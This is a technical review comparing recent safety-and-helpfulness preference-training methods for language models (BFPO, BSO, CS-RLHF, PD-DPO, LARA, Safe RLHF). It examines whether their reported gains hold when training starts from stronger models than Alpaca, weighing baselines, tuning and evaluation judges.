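Training that starts from a model stronger than Alpaca can still improve both helpfulness and safety, but ordinary DPO can produce these gains too. In a 2026 comparison that started from models already trained to follow instructions, Safe RLHF made answers safer but less helpful, so its gain in helpfulness may not hold. Few papers address this question, and those that change the starting model usually also change the data, judges or rival methods, so nobody can yet say how quickly the gains shrink.

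A model can be stronger than Alpaca because it was built on a newer pretrained model, learned from better example answers, or has already had preference training. Fine-tuning a newer pretrained model on Alpaca's examples provides only the first advantage. In the RePO study, a model made this way gave harmful answers about as often as Alpaca did.

### What recent papers start from

Five methods published since 2024 show the range of starting models:

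- Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, combine helpfulness rankings and safety labels in one DPO-like loss, called BFPO.
- Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace Safe RLHF's moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. Their method is CS-RLHF.
- Du and colleagues train with DPO in two stages. Their method is PD-DPO.
- Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, generalize SafeDPO.
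- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which leaves the model unchanged and chooses among its answers.

| Method | Starting model | Plain DPO or RLHF baseline | Settings varied | Judges | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFPO, first test | Mistral 7B after SFT | DPO, IPO and PPO | BFPO's only | AlpacaEval 2, HarmBench classifier | Both qualities rise, but IPO comes close |
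| BFPO, second test | Zephyr 7B | DPO, IPO and PPO | BFPO's only | Same | Both rise with every method, safety most with BFPO |
| CS-RLHF | Alpaca-7B, following Safe RLHF | None in the main comparison | Penalty weight | Humans | Preferred to Safe RLHF |
| PD-DPO | Alpaca-7B (reproduced) | DPO on harmlessness rankings | Weight on safety | Beaver v1 reward and cost models, GPT-4 | Behind Beaver v3 on PKU-SafeRLHF |
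| BSO | Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | None | BSO's only | Unified reward and cost models, DeepSeek-V4 | Both rise, with a smaller lead on Llama |
| LARA | Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B after SFT on Alpaca's examples | None | Weight and limit on cost | Unified reward and cost models, GPT-4o-mini | Safe RLHF has the best balance on Llama |

Two of the five methods start from Alpaca, and another uses Alpaca's examples. Only BFPO and BSO start from models with better instruction training, and only BFPO was compared with plain DPO.

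### BFPO on Mistral and Zephyr

BFPO trains on 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of ordinary instructions with answers ranked for helpfulness, and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Zhang and colleagues treat every UltraFeedback answer as safe. For each pair, the loss sets a target for how far training should shift the odds between the two answers:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x)} - \frac{g}{\tau}\right)^2, \qquad g = \tfrac{3}{2}s_h - \tfrac{1}{2}s_l - \alpha.$$

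Here $y_h$ is the more helpful answer, $y_l$ is the less helpful one, and $s$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. The coefficient $\tau$ serves the same purpose as $\beta$ in DPO. The targets below are for the main setting, $\alpha = 0.5$.

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | g | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful | 1 | The more helpful answer, strongly |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | The more helpful answer |
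| Harmful | Harmful | −0.5 | The less helpful answer |
| Harmful | Safe | −1 | The safe answer, strongly |

SafeDPO drops pairs in which both answers are harmful, whereas BFPO uses them to train the model to prefer a vague harmful answer over a detailed one.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss has the same ideal result as ordinary RLHF on a single combined reward. At $\alpha = 0.5$, their general formula gives the reward

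$$\big(s(y) + \bar{s} - 1\big)\big(h(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big),$$

where $s(y)$ is the probability that people judge the answer safe, $\bar{s}$ is the average of that probability over the model's answers to the prompt, and $h(y)$ is the probability that people find the answer more helpful than another of the model's answers. If half the model's answers are safe, the first factor is 0.5 for a safe answer and −0.5 for a harmful one. Helpfulness then raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers the reward of a harmful one. If 90% are safe, the factors are 0.9 and −0.1, so helpfulness in a safe answer counts almost twice as much as before. The combined reward thus shifts toward helpfulness as the model gets safer, a little like a falling Lagrange multiplier. In the actual training, though, the pairs come from a fixed dataset, so the average does not follow the model.

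The first test started from Mistral 7B, a 2023 pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of chatbot conversations, and on safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then compared BFPO with several baselines, including IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. When DPO and IPO were trained on both UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answer was the more helpful one in each UltraFeedback pair and the safer one in each PKU-SafeRLHF pair. The table reports helpfulness as length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and safety as the average share of harmless answers on four sets of prompts, according to the HarmBench classifier.

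| Model | Helpfulness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only (released Zephyr model) | 10.99% | 62.94% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34% | 96.91% |
| DPO, both datasets | 14.71% | 39.71% |
| IPO, both datasets | 13.15% | 89.76% |
| PPO with a public reward model | 10.83% | 64.88% |
| BFPO | 13.33% | 95.24% |
| Beaver v3 | 1.00% | 91.23% |

BFPO scored 2 points higher than the helpfulness-only model on helpfulness and 32 points higher on safety. IPO improved nearly as much, by 2 and 27 points, without a combined reward or a constraint. BFPO scored 5.5 points higher than IPO on safety.

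Even that advantage may not be reliable. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.1 should barely affect BFPO's training, yet its share of harmless responses fell from 92.87% to 87.39%, a change as large as its lead over IPO. BFPO also drew equal numbers of examples from the two datasets in each step, while the baselines used a simple mixture. Without this balancing and with $\alpha$ at 0, BFPO scored 15.59% on helpfulness and 88.76% on safety, so it was more helpful than IPO but slightly less safe. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, BFPO led IPO by less than a point on safety and by 1.6 points on helpfulness.

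The tuning was also uneven. Every method used $\tau = 0.01$, taken from Zephyr's original training, and the researchers tried other settings only for BFPO. At $\tau = 0.1$, BFPO fell to 6.4% on helpfulness and 81.45% on safety, well below IPO at 0.01. Plain DPO on both datasets looks like a particularly weak baseline, since it was less safe than a model trained on helpfulness data alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the helpfulness data dominating the mixture. But IPO reached 90% on safety with the same mixture, so the mixture alone cannot explain DPO's poor result.

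Human evaluators strongly preferred Beaver v3 to Alpaca, yet it won only 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 (last row of the table), while Zephyr won 11% without any safety method. The IPO model was about as safe as Beaver v3 and won 13%. These models differ in pretraining and data as well as in method, but a better starting point and broader instruction data improved everyday helpfulness far more than Safe RLHF had improved Alpaca's.

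The second test checks more directly whether the gains hold when training starts from a stronger model, because it began with Zephyr, a chat model already trained on preferences. Zhang and colleagues had Zephyr answer 9,000 harmful prompts twice each. They kept the roughly 1,500 prompts that had produced harmful answers and used a public ranking model to decide which answer to each was more helpful. Training took about 10 minutes on four GPUs.

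| Model | Helpfulness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 10.99% | 62.94% |
| + DPO | 13.07% | 74.39% |
| + IPO | 13.74% | 72.82% |
| + PPO with a public reward model | 12.56% | 65.02% |
| + BFPO | 14.41% | 88.79% |

The helpfulness scores come from the full results in the appendix, because the paper's main table gives the same 13.07% for all three baselines, apparently by mistake.

Every method improved both scores, so a rise in both does not require a constraint or a combined reward, even when training starts from a model that is already good at chat. The gains in helpfulness are small compared with the standard error, which is about 1.2 points for a win rate near 13% on 805 prompts. BFPO's 14-point lead over DPO in safety is much larger. However, the same HarmBench classifier labeled the training answers and judged the results, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how the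 DPO baseline ranked two harmful answers. DPO trained on pairs reordered with SafeDPO's rules would have been a fairer baseline.

### BSO on instruction-tuned models

Nguyen and colleagues started from the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, which had already been trained to follow instructions. They trained these models further on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and compared BSO with SFT, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO.

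BSO reorders and drops pairs as SafeDPO does, then reweights the remaining pairs. It builds on a reward that subtracts a fixed penalty $C$ for every harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues show that a logistic loss on this reward is exactly SafeDPO, with $C$ as its safety margin. Other losses have the same ideal model but weight the pairs differently during training.

With the logistic loss, a pair's weight can never exceed 1. The loss chosen for BSO has no such ceiling. Its weight is

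$$W = \frac{R^{1+a} + R^{-a}}{4},$$

where $a$ controls the amplification. At the start of training, $R$ is 1 for two safe answers and $e^{C}$ for a safe answer paired with a harmful one. With the published settings, $C = 30$ and $a = 0.2$, the first kind of pair has a weight of 0.5 and the second about $10^{15}$. The researchers cap the size of each update, which keeps training from blowing up. But if the code follows the formula, the mixed pairs would determine the direction of almost every early update.

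According to Peking University's unified reward and cost models, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO all made models safer than the SFT baseline but somewhat less helpful, while BSO improved both safety and helpfulness. DeepSeek-V4, which judged the Llama models, also ranked BSO first on both measures, and its scores showed that Safe RLHF and SACPO increased safety but reduced helpfulness.

This is the clearest sign that Safe RLHF's gain in both qualities can turn into a gain in one and a loss in the other. In the 7B SafeDPO comparison, which started from an Alpaca model, the same unified reward model rated Safe RLHF more helpful than its starting point. One likely reason for the difference is that an instruction-tuned model already gives full, organized answers, so preference training has less to add. The starting model may not fully explain the difference, though, because in the RePO study Safe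 RLHF slightly lowered reward even when training started from Alpaca-7B.

The SFT baseline is also hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues started all methods from the public Instruct models but did not report those models' scores before further training. If SFT trained the models to imitate PKU-SafeRLHF's answers, many of which are harmful, it could have made fairly safe models less safe. Some of the later safety gain would then only be a recovery of the safety lost during SFT.

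BSO's lead was smaller on Llama than on Qwen, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to Llama's better-aligned start. That fits the idea that gains shrink as starting models improve, but it is also plausible that BSO's settings suited Qwen better, since they tried eight values of $C$ and six of $a$ on that model. The choice of $a$ mattered a great deal, as both scores collapsed at $a = 0.6$ and above. They describe no similar search for SafeDPO, whose margin is the same quantity as $C$, and they don't include plain DPO as a baseline. Each run took 20 to 45 minutes on one GPU, so tuning a DPO baseline well would have been practical.

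### Safe RLHF on newer pretrained models

The LARA study tested Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B after fine-tuning both on Alpaca's examples, so it changed the pretrained model but kept the weak SFT data.

LARA generates 20 answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$, without training the language model further. It sets $\lambda$ with the same kind of calculation as MoCAN, using a separate set of 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. On 1,024 test prompts, the Llama version of LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, as scored by the unified reward and cost models. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods on Llama, and GPT-4o-mini's evaluation gave the same result.

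Safe RLHF can therefore do well on a newer pretrained model, and here it did better than SafeDPO, the reverse of the 7B result. The comparison somewhat favored Safe RLHF, because the researchers set its harm limit separately for each starting model but ran SafeDPO with the settings published for a different model. They also wrote their own version of SafeDPO because no public code was available. The test had no plain DPO or PPO baseline, so it is unclear how much of Safe RLHF's success came from the constraint.

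GPT-4o-mini, like GPT-4 in the SafeDPO study, did not fully separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Its scores for the two had a correlation of 0.73 across the tested methods, compared with 0.13 for the unified models.

LARA's calibration also shows a practical problem with reusing one starting model's harm limit for another. The table lists the weight Llama needed to meet each limit.

| Highest average cost allowed | Weight on cost (λ) | Average cost achieved |
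|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No weight was enough | – |

At a limit of −3, the value used in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, choosing answers for helpfulness reward alone already met the limit, so the constraint would have had no effect. A limit slightly stricter than −4 made the weight on cost so large that reward hardly counted. The LARA paper set the limit at −4 for Llama but at a much looser 0.8 for Qwen, explaining that the Llama model started with a lower average cost.

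Those numbers may be a weaker measure of actual harm than they seem. The researchers say they trained their cost models on harmfulness rankings with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. Without safety labels to fix the zero point, a cost of −3 from one cost model need not mean the same as −3 from another. A developer who applies a constrained method to a new starting model therefore has to recheck what the cost limit means before reusing it.

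### New methods that still start from Alpaca

CS-RLHF keeps Safe RLHF's training setup but changes the cost model and the penalty. The new cost model is a version of Llama 2 Chat, fine-tuned on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe. Training then maximizes

$$J_R - \lambda \max(J_C, 0),$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The penalty disappears once the average is low enough. Pandit and colleagues keep $\lambda$ fixed after trying several values. They prove that with a large enough $\lambda$, the ideal solution exceeds the limit by at most a chosen small amount. As in Safe RLHF, the limit applies only to the average.

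Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model can classify a safe answer as harmful because rankings outweigh the safety labels in training. They reason that five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels. This count seems to understate the labels' influence, since Safe RLHF's loss includes the labels of both answers in every comparison. Their test results are more persuasive. Of 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF, its cost model classified only 94 as safe, although experts confirmed that at least 714 were. A cost model trained on Alpaca's answers may therefore be inaccurate on unfamiliar prompts and answers, which would affect any later study that uses it to train or score a stronger model.

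In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF had a win rate of 54% against Safe RLHF on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, counting each tie as half a win. Its win rates against SACPO were 60% on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness, though the harmlessness lead could be due to chance. These results support replacing the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty, but the new cost model may account for much of the improvement. They cannot show whether either change would help a model stronger than Alpaca.

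The PD-DPO results are less favorable to DPO-based methods. Du and colleagues trained PD-DPO with four fixed weights on safety, and also trained a version that adjusted the weight using Peking University's unified cost model. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test prompts, most of the fixed-weight versions did better than harmlessness-only DPO and SafeDPO, but every PD-DPO version did worse than Beaver v3. PD-DPO did best on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

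Beaver v3 had three rounds of preference data, so its lead can't be attributed to constrained reinforcement learning alone. The main comparison also used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round as judges, and these may favor models from the same project. PD-DPO provides little evidence about stronger starting models, because all of its own training began with Alpaca.

### Larger models and models that read images

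Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on models from 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters and report that it scales reliably. This is useful evidence that the method does not depend on one model size. It is weaker evidence that SafeDPO would improve a model that already answers well and refuses appropriately, because adding parameters does not by itself give a model either skill.

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied constrained training to models that take images as well as text. They built a new dataset with separate helpfulness and safety rankings and three levels of harm. They report that their method improved safety by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. Training was highly unstable, so they added a bound to the constraint to steady it. When a run stalled, they often could not tell whether the data, the settings or constrained optimization itself was at fault.

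Here too, one model had more room to improve than the other. On the new dataset's prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 56.5% of the time, while the newer Qwen2-VL-7B did so 27.6% of the time, so a single percentage is not enough to tell whether the method works equally well on both.
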